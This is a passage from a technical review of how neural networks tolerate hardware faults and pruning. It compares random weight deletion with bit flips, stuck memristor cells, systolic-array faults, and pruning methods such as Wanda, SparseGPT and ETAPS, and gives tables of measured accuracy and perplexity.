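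Training shows a similar sensitivity to exponent bits. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied hardware errors that change results without warning. They trained a language model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps. In about one step in ten, they flipped the bit at one chosen position in some of the bfloat16 numbers entering the model's matrix multiplications. Flips in the top three exponent bits produced undefined values, and flips in the next two raised the final loss beyond its normal variation. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no measurable effect.

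These faults occurred during computation. The researchers restored each original number straight after the faulty instruction, so a fault could change the stored weights only through the training updates that followed. The experiment is good evidence that flips in exponent bits are dangerous in bfloat16, but it doesn't measure how well a finished model tolerates damaged weights.

### Redundancy and model size

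Redundant weights protect a large model less against random bit flips than against random deletions. The neuron with 1,000 inputs from the earlier sections has a sum of 10. Deleting one weight changes the sum by 0.05, and many such changes partly cancel. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight in float16 changes the sum by about 3,277. In a neuron with a million inputs and a sum of 10,000, the deletion would be negligible, but the flip would still change the sum by about a third. In bfloat16, no realistic width would make the change from a flip small relative to the sum.

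A larger model also has more bits that can flip. Each weight has one top exponent bit, so a model with N weights should have about Nq top-exponent flips at bit error rate q. The chance of at least one such flip is 1 − e^(−Nq).

Ko and colleagues tested three models in bfloat16 and ran 100 random trials for each model at each rate. They measured accuracy on photographs for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and on science questions for two of Meta's Llama language models. The table compares their results with the chance that at least one weight has its top exponent bit flipped.

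| Model | Weights | Bit error rate | Expected top-exponent flips | Chance of at least one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 10⁻⁹ | 0.025 | 2% | Essentially unchanged |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 10⁻⁸ | 0.25 | 22% | Most runs fairly accurate, some collapse |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 92% | Most runs near zero |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.12 | 11% | Some runs collapse |
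| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 | 70% | Most runs collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 | 55% | Noticeable loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 8 | Over 99.9% | All runs at chance |

The match is close, even though Ko and colleagues also flipped bits in the signals between neurons, which the calculation leaves out. The number of weights alone explains most of the difference in fragility between Llama-3.1-8B and ResNet-50. Llama-3.1-8B has about 320 times as many weights, and it failed at bit-flip rates about a hundred to a thousand times lower. Ko and colleagues suggest that language models are more fragile because their architecture amplifies a single wrong value and carries it from layer to layer, which may also contribute.

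Reagen and colleagues' results also count against the idea that size protects a network. At the highest bit-flip rates they found harmless, VGG16 would have about 9 flipped bits among its 135 million weights, while the small digit classifier would have about 58 among 600,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because VGG16 has the harder task of choosing among 1,000 classes.

Larger models can still do better when every model receives the same number of flips. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.048 after 5,000 flips, compared with 0.584 for one with 70 billion. But if both ran on hardware with the same bit error rate, the larger model would receive about 47 times as many flips. In *SANAI* (2026), size made little practical difference at high flip rates. With at least 1% of bits flipped, unprotected language models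 of every size answered questions no better than guessing. The larger models had lower perplexity, but it was still between 100 and 100,000.

The spare capacity in mixture-of-experts models does help. These models send each word through only a few of their many blocks of weights, called experts, so a fault in an expert has no effect while that expert is unused. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same family that has about 42 billion parameters. One flipped weight bit lowered the smaller model's score on a set of science questions by 1.4 points and the larger model's by 0.7. These figures are again per flip, and at the same bit error rate the larger model would have about eleven times as many flips.

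Bit flips can't give integer weights enormous values, but they can still make a model collapse. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 0.03%, or roughly 200,000 flipped bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. When they analyzed representative failures, they found single flips that could cause a collapse.

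In the traced cases, the flipped bit belonged to a weight that multiplies an unusually large input, about 6 at its peak, while the surrounding inputs were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The error in a neuron's sum is the change in the weight times the input, so the same flip caused at least 30 times as much error there as it would have with most of the surrounding inputs. Deleting a single weight can also ruin some models, but deletion changes a weight only by its own magnitude, whereas flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps however small it is.

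As expected, redundancy protected the network against almost all of the 200,000 errors, but it failed against one. With 5.2% of trials ending in collapse, a test of 20 trials would have about a one-in-three chance of producing no collapses.

### Range limits and clipping

The worst flips produce abnormally large numbers, so a common defence is to limit how large a number can be. Geissler and colleagues recorded the normal range of the signals in each part of a network and added checks for values outside it. They mainly compared capping such values at the edge of the range with setting them to zero.

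For weight faults, replacing the values with zero reduced misclassifications more than 50-fold, to about 1% or less. Capping them was much less effective, particularly in AlexNet and VGG-16. This fits the earlier comparison of stuck weights, because capping leaves a signal stuck at its maximum, while zeroing deletes it. Neither method could repair infinite or undefined values, which still appeared in 22% of VGG-16's runs and 26% of AlexNet's with ten faults per image.

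Fuengfusin and Tamukoh limited the weights instead in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024). Their networks pass every stored weight through the function tanh, which hardly changes small numbers but never exceeds 1 in size. A weight that has jumped to 3,277 becomes 1. The table gives their results at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ for ResNet18, an image classifier with nearly 12 million weights, on 1,000 classes of photographs.

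| Format | No flips, no limit | Flips, no limit | Flips, tanh limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float32 | 69.76% | 0.10% | 67.26% |
| Float16 | 69.75% | 0.10% | 67.48% |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 66.87% | 48.04% | 62.58% |

Without a limit on weight size, both floating-point versions fell to chance level, while the 8-bit version kept most of its accuracy. With the limit, the floating-point versions did better than the 8-bit one. The limit caps weights that would otherwise become extremely large, but capped weights are harmless only while they are rare. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, about 1,200 weights would be capped, and accuracy fell by more than half.

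The 8-bit version lost almost 19 points without a limit because its range was far too wide. The format covers −4 to just under 4 in steps of 1/32, so the typical flip of 52 steps changes a weight by 1.6. That is more than 30 times the change from deleting a weight of 0.05. Deletion is a poor substitute for bit flips even in an integer format if the weights use only a small part of the range.

Stutz and colleagues limited the size of the weights during training, a method called weight clipping. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR10 images that their 8-bit networks misclassified.

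| Method | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantisation only | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 |
| With weights clipped to ±0.1 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 |
| With clipping and random bit errors in training | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 |

Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping works by changing how the network computes its answer. Training rewards confident answers, which need large output scores, and a network with small weights can reach those scores only by using more of them. In the terms used earlier for deletion, clipping raises the effective number of contributors. The smaller range also shrinks the error from each flip, but this doesn't explain the benefit, because the relative damage stays the same if every weight and every error shrinks by the same factor.

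One test of this explanation was to train a network to be less confident, which should weaken the pressure to use more weights. With weights clipped to ±0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, this training raised the share of misclassified images from 13.08% to 29.40%. The same mechanism should help against deletion, so a deletion test could detect much of the benefit of clipping.

Liu and Chen take a different approach, which is to spread out the influence of large inputs. Their method mixes each layer's inputs before multiplying them by the weights, and changes the weights to compensate, so that no single weight multiplies an extreme value. They saw no collapses in 1,000 trials with random bit flips on the models they tested.

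Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, used deletion to limit the damage from bit flips. They added a check bit to each 16-bit weight, which reveals any odd number of flips among the 17 bits, and set the weight to zero whenever the check failed. This helps for most weights, because an undetected flip in a 16-bit integer can move a weight by half its range, usually much further than deletion would.

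A deletion test with p ≈ 17q, where q is the bit error rate, exactly imitates the detected faults in such a system. The check misses pairs of flips, which have a probability of about 136q² per weight. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, a network with a million weights would have about 17,000 deleted weights and 136 with undetected errors. If the weights were in float16, about 16 of those errors would involve the top exponent bit, and the deletion test would include none of them.

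## Hardware faults that delete weights, and those that do not

Few hardware faults simply delete a weight. Many chips that compute inside their memory store each weight in a pair of cells, and one dead cell can erase the weight, leave it unchanged or reverse its sign. When a digital chip deletes a weight, it has usually detected a fault and substituted zero, because a missing weight tends to do less harm than a wrong one.

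### Cells that store weights as conductance

A memristor crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The cell's conductance G, which measures how easily it passes current, stores the weight. The chip applies each input as a voltage V to one row, and each cell in that row passes a current GV. The currents in a column add up on the shared wire, so the total, ΣGᵢVᵢ, is the weighted sum of one neuron. Most of this research uses resistive memory (ReRAM or RRAM) cells.

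A stuck-off cell stays at low conductance, and a stuck-on cell stays at high conductance. If one cell holds a whole weight and its lowest conductance is close to zero, a stuck-off fault effectively deletes that weight, as it did in Khan and Sabuj's simulation.

The lowest conductance a cell can have is often well above zero. *XBTorch* (Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a crossbar simulator and gives an example in which the cells range from 133 to 233 microsiemens (µS). A cell stuck at the bottom of that range still passes 57% of the maximum current. Other chips spread a weight over several one-bit cells, and *FTT-NAS* notes that a stuck cell then freezes only one bit of the weight.

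In *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer*, Drolet, Dawant and colleagues (2023) tested 320 real titanium dioxide cells and counted a cell as stuck if 75 full-strength pulses failed to change its state. Working cells had conductances between 100 and 400 µS. To imitate stuck-off cells, they drew conductances uniformly between 10 and 100 µS. Some of the stuck-on cells had drifted to a high conductance over time.

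Rates for each fault are harder to find. Drolet and colleagues cite crossbars in which 95% to 100% of the cells work, but don't give separate rates for the two faults. In training, they assumed a rate of 0.5% for each. Xiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Drop-Connect as a Fault-Tolerance Approach for RRAM-based Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, quote a figure of 9.04% from earlier research for cells that always read as zero. They describe it as a share of all faults, not of all cells, so converting it to a deletion rate requires the total fault rate.

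### Two cells for each weight

Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store a signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells, W = G⁺ − G⁻. *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* (Sawal and Wong, 2024) simulates a circuit in which one cell of each pair carries the size of the weight and the other stays at minimum conductance as a reference. A designer could also set both cells to intermediate conductances. The table shows what happens to a weight of +0.6 in each layout, assuming conductance ranges from 0 to 1.

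| Fault | One carrier, one reference (0.6 − 0) | Both cells in use (0.8 − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| G⁺ stuck off | 0 | −0.2 |
| G⁻ stuck off | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| G⁺ stuck on | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| G⁻ stuck on | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Both stuck off | 0 | 0 |
| Both stuck on | 0 | 0 |

If one cell carries the weight and the other serves as a reference, one of the four possible single-cell faults deletes the weight, but none does when both cells carry it. For example, if G⁺ is then stuck off, the remaining weight is −G⁻, which has the wrong sign.

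Random deletion therefore imitates stuck-off faults well only in the carrier-and-reference layout. If each cell sticks off with probability p, the deletion rate is also about p, because half of the stuck-off cells are references already at the minimum. The match also depends on the conductance at which the cells stick. In Drolet and colleagues' simulation, the reference is at 100 µS and the carrier sticks somewhere between 10 and 100 µS, so a positive weight becomes slightly negative. In the worst case, the negative weight's magnitude is 30% of the largest possible weight.

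*FTT-NAS* models a stuck-off cell by setting its weight to zero, and a stuck-on cell by setting its weight to the maximum with its original sign. This covers faults in the carrier but not a stuck-on reference, which turns a weight of 0.6 into −0.4.

*STAR* covers more cases because it injects faults into the two cells of a pair separately. If each cell has a 10% chance of failing, 19% of the weights have at least one faulty cell, but only 0.5% have the same fault in both cells. The paper also varies the mix of faults in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, with the fault rate held at 10%. Ordinary retraining largely failed once half of the faults were stuck on. The paper's repair method steers the damaged network towards the average activity it had for each class before the faults. With 90% of the faults stuck on, this method still reached 44.76% accuracy, compared with 66.38%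 for the intact network. A deletion test would miss most of this difficulty because it leaves out stuck-on faults.

The share of affected weights is also higher than the share of stuck cells, because each weight is stored in a pair of cells. In one of Yousuf and colleagues' simulations, 20% of the cells were stuck high or low, so about 36% of the pairs had at least one stuck cell. A digit classifier's accuracy fell below 40%, but storing several copies of each layer and averaging their outputs raised it above 80%.

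Sawal and Wong, by contrast, found that stuck-on and stuck-off faults did equal harm. Their simulated damage set both cells of a pair to the same conductance, so the two currents cancelled and both kinds of fault in effect deleted the weight (see the last two rows of the table). Their network classified 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, and for most shapes of damage its accuracy stayed above 90% until about 300 of the 3,250 pairs in its first array had failed. When they instead gave the two cells different values within the normal operating range, damage to about 10% of the pairs reduced accuracy to below 60%.

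A manufacturing problem that affects a whole region of the chip could plausibly damage both cells in a pair equally, which is the case Sawal and Wong had in mind. Independent faults rarely cause equal damage. If 1% of cells stick on at random, only one pair in 10,000 has both stuck on.

### Repairing a weight through its partner

Trejo Pizzo (2025), in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, argues that paired cells make weights much safer. If each cell fails with probability p_f, Trejo Pizzo calculates the chance of losing a weight as p_f², since both cells have to fail. A fault rate of 1% per cell would then delete only 0.01% of the weights.

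This assumes that a controller finds the stuck cell, measures its conductance and reprograms the healthy partner to restore the difference. Without reprogramming, about 2% of the pairs would contain a faulty cell.

Adjusting the working partner can't restore every weight. For the earlier weight of +0.6, the controller can recover the exact value if G⁺ sticks on at 1, by setting G⁻ to 0.4, or if G⁻ sticks off, by setting G⁺ to 0.6. But if G⁺ sticks off, W is −G⁻, and if G⁻ sticks on, W is G⁺ − 1. Neither can be positive, so the best the controller can do is match the partner to the stuck cell, which makes the weight zero.

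If the four faults are equally likely, half of the pairs with one faulty cell lose their weight. At a fault rate of 1% per cell, the network then loses about 1% of its weights, a hundred times the figure from the formula. Trejo Pizzo says that the partner cell compensates only partly, within its achievable range, but the formula omits that limit.

Reprogramming is still worthwhile because it replaces a weight of −0.4 with a zero. It also makes the deletion test more realistic. If a chip repairs its pairs this way and its cells stick at the ends of their range, a test at p ≈ p_f imitates the remaining damage fairly well.

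### Conflicting names

Papers disagree about what to call a fault that sets a weight to zero. In *FTT-NAS*, a stuck-at-0 fault leaves the cell at high resistance and the weight at zero, while a stuck-at-1 fault leaves the cell at low resistance and the weight at its maximum. *STAR* also uses stuck-at-0 for a cell that has collapsed to its off state. Xiang and colleagues use the opposite name, defining a stuck-at-1 fault as a cell trapped in a "high state" whose weight always reads as 0.

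A reader who combines a fault rate from one paper with an accuracy curve from another could therefore pair the rate for stuck-off cells with the accuracy for stuck-on cells. Terms such as "stuck off" and "stuck at minimum conductance" avoid this confusion. The effect on the weight still depends on whether the chip uses one cell or two to store each weight.

### Training for missing cells

Xiang and colleagues used DropConnect, the training method that sets random weights to zero, to prepare networks for crossbars with stuck cells. Because different weights are zeroed throughout training, the network doesn't have to be retrained for the particular faults on each chip. After training, they froze the weights and ran one more pass through the data at the expected fault rate to update the means and variances stored by batch normalisation, which would otherwise be wrong for the damaged network.

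The paper reports tests of three image classifiers on CIFAR10, with each result averaged over 100 simulated crossbars with random faults. The networks did best when the deletion rate in training was higher than the fault rate in use, although deletion rates above 30% to 40% in training harmed even the intact network. With 10% of the weights deleted, VGG13 and MobileNet V2 lost less than 2% of their accuracy. Reported losses were 4% to 10% at a fault rate of 20%, and 6% to 20% at 30%.

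The paper also reports that MobileNet V2 lost less than 1% accuracy at a fault rate of 30%. This shows less robustness than the fault rate suggests, because the researchers ran all the 1×1 convolutions, which mix channels without using neighbouring pixels, on fault-free hardware. These layers hold most of MobileNet V2's weights. A typical block takes in 64 channels, expands them to 384, and reduces them to 64 again. Its 1×1 layers have 49,152 weights and its remaining layer has 3,456, so a fault rate of 30% in that layer affects only about 2% of the block's weights.

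ResNet20, a smaller network, was harder to protect. Xiang and colleagues gave it up to 60% more channels, which reduced its loss to 0.2% at a fault rate of 10%, 3% at 20% and about 7% at 30%. They estimate that adding 60% more channels multiplies the network's running time and energy use each by about two and a half.

All of these tests used zeros, so they don't show how stuck-on cells would affect the networks. Drolet and colleagues trained a tiny network with more realistic faults, replacing random cells with conductances based on their measurements of stuck-off and stuck-on cells, and also imitating programming errors. They then simulated 10,000 transfers of the network onto a crossbar. After this training, 79.5% of the test points came out right in at least 95% of the transfers, compared with 18.5% after ordinary training. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of training with stuck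 cells from the benefit of training with programming errors.

### Turning errors into zeros on digital chips

Digital accelerators often multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total down its column. Zhang, Gu and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the logic gates of a 256 × 256 array modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (*Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, 2018). Four faulty units out of 65,536 reduced a speech recogniser's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected the high-order bits of a unit's output, which caused large errors in the totals.

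Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a bypass wire that carries the running total around a faulty unit. Skipping the unit has exactly the same effect as deleting its weights, whereas loading a weight of zero leaves the total passing through faulty circuits that can still corrupt it. The bypass adds about 9% to the area of the array.

With the bypass, the speech recogniser and a digit classifier kept nearly all their accuracy when a quarter of the units were faulty. That is about 4,000 times as many faulty units as had ruined the speech recogniser without the bypass. With half of the units faulty, both networks needed retraining to stay close to their original accuracy. AlexNet lost accuracy with far fewer faulty units, but retraining limited its loss to 8% when half were faulty.

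A random deletion test at p = 0.25 would have been a reasonable guide to how the speech recogniser performed on a repaired chip. On the unrepaired chip, only about 0.006% of weights were on faulty units, and a deletion test at that rate would have predicted no visible loss.

A memory check can also replace a faulty weight with zero, which Qin and colleagues call "weight nulling". In their tests, the check bit was one of a weight's 16 bits, so the deletion rate was about 16 times the bit error rate q. Adding a check bit to a full 16-bit weight would make it about 17 times. The table shows the highest bit error rate at which each network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy. The last column is calculated from that rate.

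| Task | Without the check | With the check | Weights deleted, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.012 | 0.021 | 25% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 0.4% |
| Film reviews (errors in one layer) | 0.012 | 0.015 | 19% of that layer |

The gain ranges from 25% for the film reviews to a factor of 250 for the cats and dogs. For most single flips, however, deletion does more harm than leaving the flip alone. Suppose the format covers −1 to 1 and the weight is 0.05, so deleting it changes it by 0.05. Ten of the fifteen bits that hold the weight change it by less than that when they flip, and if the check bit itself flips, the system deletes a correct weight. Deletion is still better on average because a few flips cause very large errors. The mean squared change from one random flip is 0.083, compared with 0.0025 from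 deletion. For weights larger than about 0.29, deletion does more damage on average than leaving the flip alone.

Undetected errors probably limit the error rate that the two photograph networks can tolerate. The check can't detect two flips in the same weight, so it leaves about 225q² wrong bits per weight. (Of the 120 possible pairs of flips, 105 leave two wrong bits in the weight, and the 15 that include the check bit leave one.) At the highest rate the cats-and-dogs network tolerated, this is 0.000014 wrong bits per weight, compared with 0.000016 without the check. The figures for CIFAR10 are 0.00023 with the check and 0.00032 without it. In both networks, the undetected flips alone come close to the error rate tolerated without the check, which suggests that the deleted weights did little harm.

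Substituting zeros helps less when the network has no redundant weights. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* points out that recovery by pruning often reduces a network's capacity, particularly in small networks where every parameter matters. Zeroing also fails if the damaged weight is essential to the network. In that case the chip has to recover the original value, for example with an error-correcting code, which Qin and colleagues estimate needs 10% to 20% more storage.

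### Dead rows, columns and regions

Random deletion removes each weight independently, but many physical faults affect a whole line or patch of weights. In a crossbar, a broken row wire removes one input from every neuron in the layer, and a broken column wire removes all the inputs to one neuron.

In this example, a layer has 10 inputs, 10 neurons and 100 weights, and every weight equals 1. For one image, only one input is active, with a value of 10. Each neuron's sum is 10, and the ten sums add up to 100. The table compares three ways of losing ten weights.

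| Damage | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of losing the whole signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random row | 90 | 30 | 10% |
| One random column | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten scattered weights | 90 | 9 | About 1 in 17 trillion |

The average number of deleted weights is the same in each case, but the effect of a dead row depends on which input it removes, while a dead column always removes one neuron. Losing a neuron may do little harm in a hidden layer, but in the output layer it gives one class the same score for every image.

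Paired cells make column faults worse. Each neuron in Sawal and Wong's circuit has two physical columns, one for G⁺ and one for G⁻. The neuron from the earlier sections has 600 weights of +0.05 and 400 of −0.05, which sum to 10. If only its G⁻ column goes dead, the neuron loses all its negative weights and the sum rises to 30. Deleting 400 weights at random would instead lower the sum to about 6, give or take 0.8.

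*Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors* (Sawal and Wong, 2025) compared six patterns of damage in each of a network's four arrays: circles, rings, rows, columns, checkerboards and circle complements, in which only a central disc survives. Both cells of each damaged pair had the same conductance, so the weights were zero. Circles and rows did the most harm in the output layer, while rings and circle complements did the most harm in the first layer. A ranking of layers by sensitivity may therefore hold only for the damage pattern tested.

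Deleting a weight can favour a wrong answer. In one example, the image was a 6. A circle of damage spreading over the output array weakened the score for 6 and deleted a strongly negative weight that had been lowering the score for 7. The circuit answered 7 with 20% of the array damaged and 8 with 30% damaged.

Sawal and Wong also trained a small network of 330 parameters to correct the circuit's answers from its ten output voltages. When trained and tested on the same pattern, it recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy for circles, rings, rows and columns. A corrector trained on rings recovered 15 to 25 points on circles, but one trained on checkerboards and tested on any other pattern, or the reverse, recovered less than 5. The patterns evidently disturb the outputs in different ways, which a single deletion rate can't describe. The study didn't include randomly scattered deletions,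 so it doesn't show how wrong an ordinary deletion test would have been.

Faults in systolic arrays also delete weights in clusters. In the mapping that Zhang and colleagues used for convolutional layers, each arithmetic unit handles all the weights that connect a given input channel to a given output channel, so bypassing one unit deletes at least nine weights together in a layer of 3×3 filters. The researchers give this as one reason AlexNet lost accuracy sooner than the other networks.

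A tester can delete random rows, columns or blocks of the weight matrix instead of individual weights. This still requires only a deletion rate, and no model of the number format. But the tester has to know where the chip stores each weight, because weights that are adjacent in the matrix may not be adjacent on the chip.

### Faults with no deletion counterpart

Many crossbar faults change weights without deleting them. Conductance drifts as atoms in a cell move, so a weight can be correct on the first day and slightly wrong a year later. Drift may affect every cell at once, whereas deletion leaves most weights unchanged.

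Programming errors are present from the start. When Drolet and colleagues repeatedly set one cell to 125 µS, the results had a standard deviation of 0.57%. Programming a cell's neighbours disturbed it much more, and the researchers allowed for changes of up to 60 µS. The cells programmed first are disturbed most, because all later programming can affect them. Gaussian weight noise imitates these errors better than deletion does, although the size of the noise should depend on the cell's position.

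Read noise changes the measured current each time the chip uses a weight. Averaging several readings reduces this noise but cannot restore a deleted weight.

Wire resistance lowers the voltage that reaches distant cells. Suppose, as a simplification, that a row loses 0.1% of its voltage at each cell. The 256th cell then receives only about 77% of the input, so its weight acts as if it were 23% too small. This resembles the shrinkage from deletion, but it follows a fixed gradient across the array rather than varying randomly. In a real crossbar, the loss also depends on how much current the other cells draw, so the same weight can have a different effect on different inputs. Trejo Pizzo's design limits the voltage loss by dividing large arrays into tiles.

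Some cells also end up in an undefined state, with a resistance that counts as neither a 0 nor a 1. According to *Online Fault Detection and Diagnosis in RRAM*, the usual memory tests miss these faults, so a chip that relies on those tests couldn't identify which weights to replace with zero.

A crossbar can lose accuracy even when all its weights are intact. It outputs currents, which converters turn into digital numbers. Yousuf and colleagues simulated a language model with 3.9 billion parameters and changed only the precision of the converters. The model's average score on five sets of questions was 61.84% with 16-bit converters, 55.71% with 8-bit and 38.86% with 4-bit.

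## Random deletion, pruning and the removal of critical weights

A failed memory cell deletes whatever weight it holds, while engineers who prune a network remove the least important weights to make it smaller, and researchers looking for weak points remove the most important ones. The effect depends heavily on which weights are removed. Some language models still work after pruning removes half of their weights, but fail after losing a single critical one.

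### One deletion rate, three amounts of damage

Suppose a layer's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The table shows how much of the layer's total squared weight disappears, depending on which weights the tester deletes.

| Weights deleted | Smallest first | At random | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.001% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 7% | 50% | 93% |
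| 90% | 56% | 90% | 99.95% |

By this measure, pruning the smallest half of the weights changes the layer about as much as deleting 7% at random, and deleting only the largest 1% changes it slightly more. Trained layers often contain a few weights far larger than a normal distribution would produce, which widens the gap between the effects of pruning small weights and deleting the largest ones.

The square of a weight is a rough guide to how much damage deleting it does, but Sulyok and colleagues' sparse image classifiers did lose accuracy fastest when the largest weights were deleted first and slowest when the smallest were deleted first.

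### How pruning methods choose

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute size and sets the smallest to zero until the network reaches a chosen sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. The ranking does not account for the inputs that the weights multiply. A weight of 0.02 with an input of 60 contributes 1.2 to its neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1 contributes 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight before the second, even though deleting the first changes the sum by more than twice as much.

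Large language models do have such inputs, because a few of their internal signals are about 100 times the usual size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, took this into account with a method called Wanda. The score of the weight from input j to neuron i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text. The method works through the model one layer at a time:

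1. Run 128 passages of text through the model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Score every weight in the layer.
3. For each neuron, set the lowest-scoring share of its weights to zero.
4. Run the text through the pruned layer, so that the next layer's scores reflect the inputs it will now receive.

Step 3 removes the same share of weights from every neuron. Sun and colleagues found that in language models this works better than ranking weights across a whole layer, but they did not find the same in image classifiers. If the loss is the error in the output of the weight's layer, the square of a weight's Wanda score equals that weight's term in the second-order loss formula.

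SparseGPT, a slightly older method, also corrects the weights that remain. Suppose a neuron computes 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂, and in the sample text the best estimate of x₂ is 0.8x₁. After deleting the weight of 0.3, SparseGPT can raise the other weight to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. The only error left comes from the part of x₂ that x₁ doesn't predict. SparseGPT's score for a weight is

Wᵢⱼ² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ,

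where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is low if the weight is small or if other inputs can stand in for input j. When the inputs are uncorrelated and λ is zero, it reduces to the square of Wanda's score. In that case the surviving weights can't compensate for the deleted one at all.

An engineer can also retrain the surviving weights with the mask fixed, or alternate between pruning and training. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternating method called ETAPS. At high sparsities it prunes in 32 steps. Between steps it trains corrections to a small share of the weights, about 1.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters. It ranks weights by their size times the average absolute gradient, and it trains on about 67 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

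### Perplexity at 50% to 90% sparsity

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The table gives Randrianantenaina and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B, one of Meta's language models, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.47.

| Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
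|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 16.00 | 1,920 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 10.79 | 77.08 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT | 7.00 | 10.20 | 27.77 | 119.4 | 1,369 |
| ETAPS (with training) | 6.66 | 7.69 | 10.99 | 14.17 | 20.98 |

LLaMA-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. At 70% sparsity and above, the magnitude-pruned model does worse than that.

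The other five models in the same comparison follow a similar pattern.

| Model | Intact | Wanda, 50% | ETAPS, 50% | Wanda, 70% | ETAPS, 70% | Wanda, 90% | ETAPS, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.60 | 38.99 | 30.79 | 344.4 | 42.85 | 4,333 | 79.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.61 | 18.39 | 14.84 | 101.0 | 20.26 | 13,000 | 54.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.71 | 13.44 | 10.33 | 212.4 | 15.67 | 18,000 | 34.74 |
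| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 12.99 | 10.14 | 146.1 | 17.12 | 13,000 | 36.01 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.97 | 5.92 | 45.19 | 9.37 | 20,000 | 17.50 |

These are single runs, but at 50% sparsity other researchers get nearly the same numbers. For LLaMA-2-7B, *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports 16.03 with magnitude pruning, 6.92 with Wanda and 7.02 with SparseGPT. Pruner-Zero, the best of the eleven published methods it compares, reaches 6.71.

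In 2023, Sun and colleagues measured how removing half of a model's weights affected its average accuracy on seven sets of questions. LLaMA-7B fell from 59.99% to 54.21% with Wanda and to 46.94% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-2-70B barely changed with Wanda (67.08% to 67.03%) but fell to 60.93% with magnitude pruning.

Wanda doesn't always do less damage than magnitude pruning. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) write that Wanda did better in every model, but their own figures for Gemma 3 1B contradict this. At 20% sparsity, the model's perplexity was 93.8 with magnitude pruning and 286 with Wanda, and Wanda was also worse at 30% and 40%. Wanda did do much better on Llama 3.2 1B, where 50% pruning raised perplexity from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning.

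Training accounts for most of ETAPS's advantage at high sparsity. Without the training, LLaMA-2-7B pruned to 90% sparsity had a perplexity of 463 instead of 20.98. Pruning in stages also helped at 90%, where four stages gave a perplexity of 22.04, compared with 34.17 when all the weights were removed at once before training. At 50% sparsity, a single stage did slightly better than several.

The ETAPS figures therefore measure how well a model recovers, which a deletion test excludes by design. The recovery is also limited. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-70B keeps about 7 billion weights, but its perplexity of 11.69 is twice that of the intact LLaMA-2-7B.

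### A random baseline for language models

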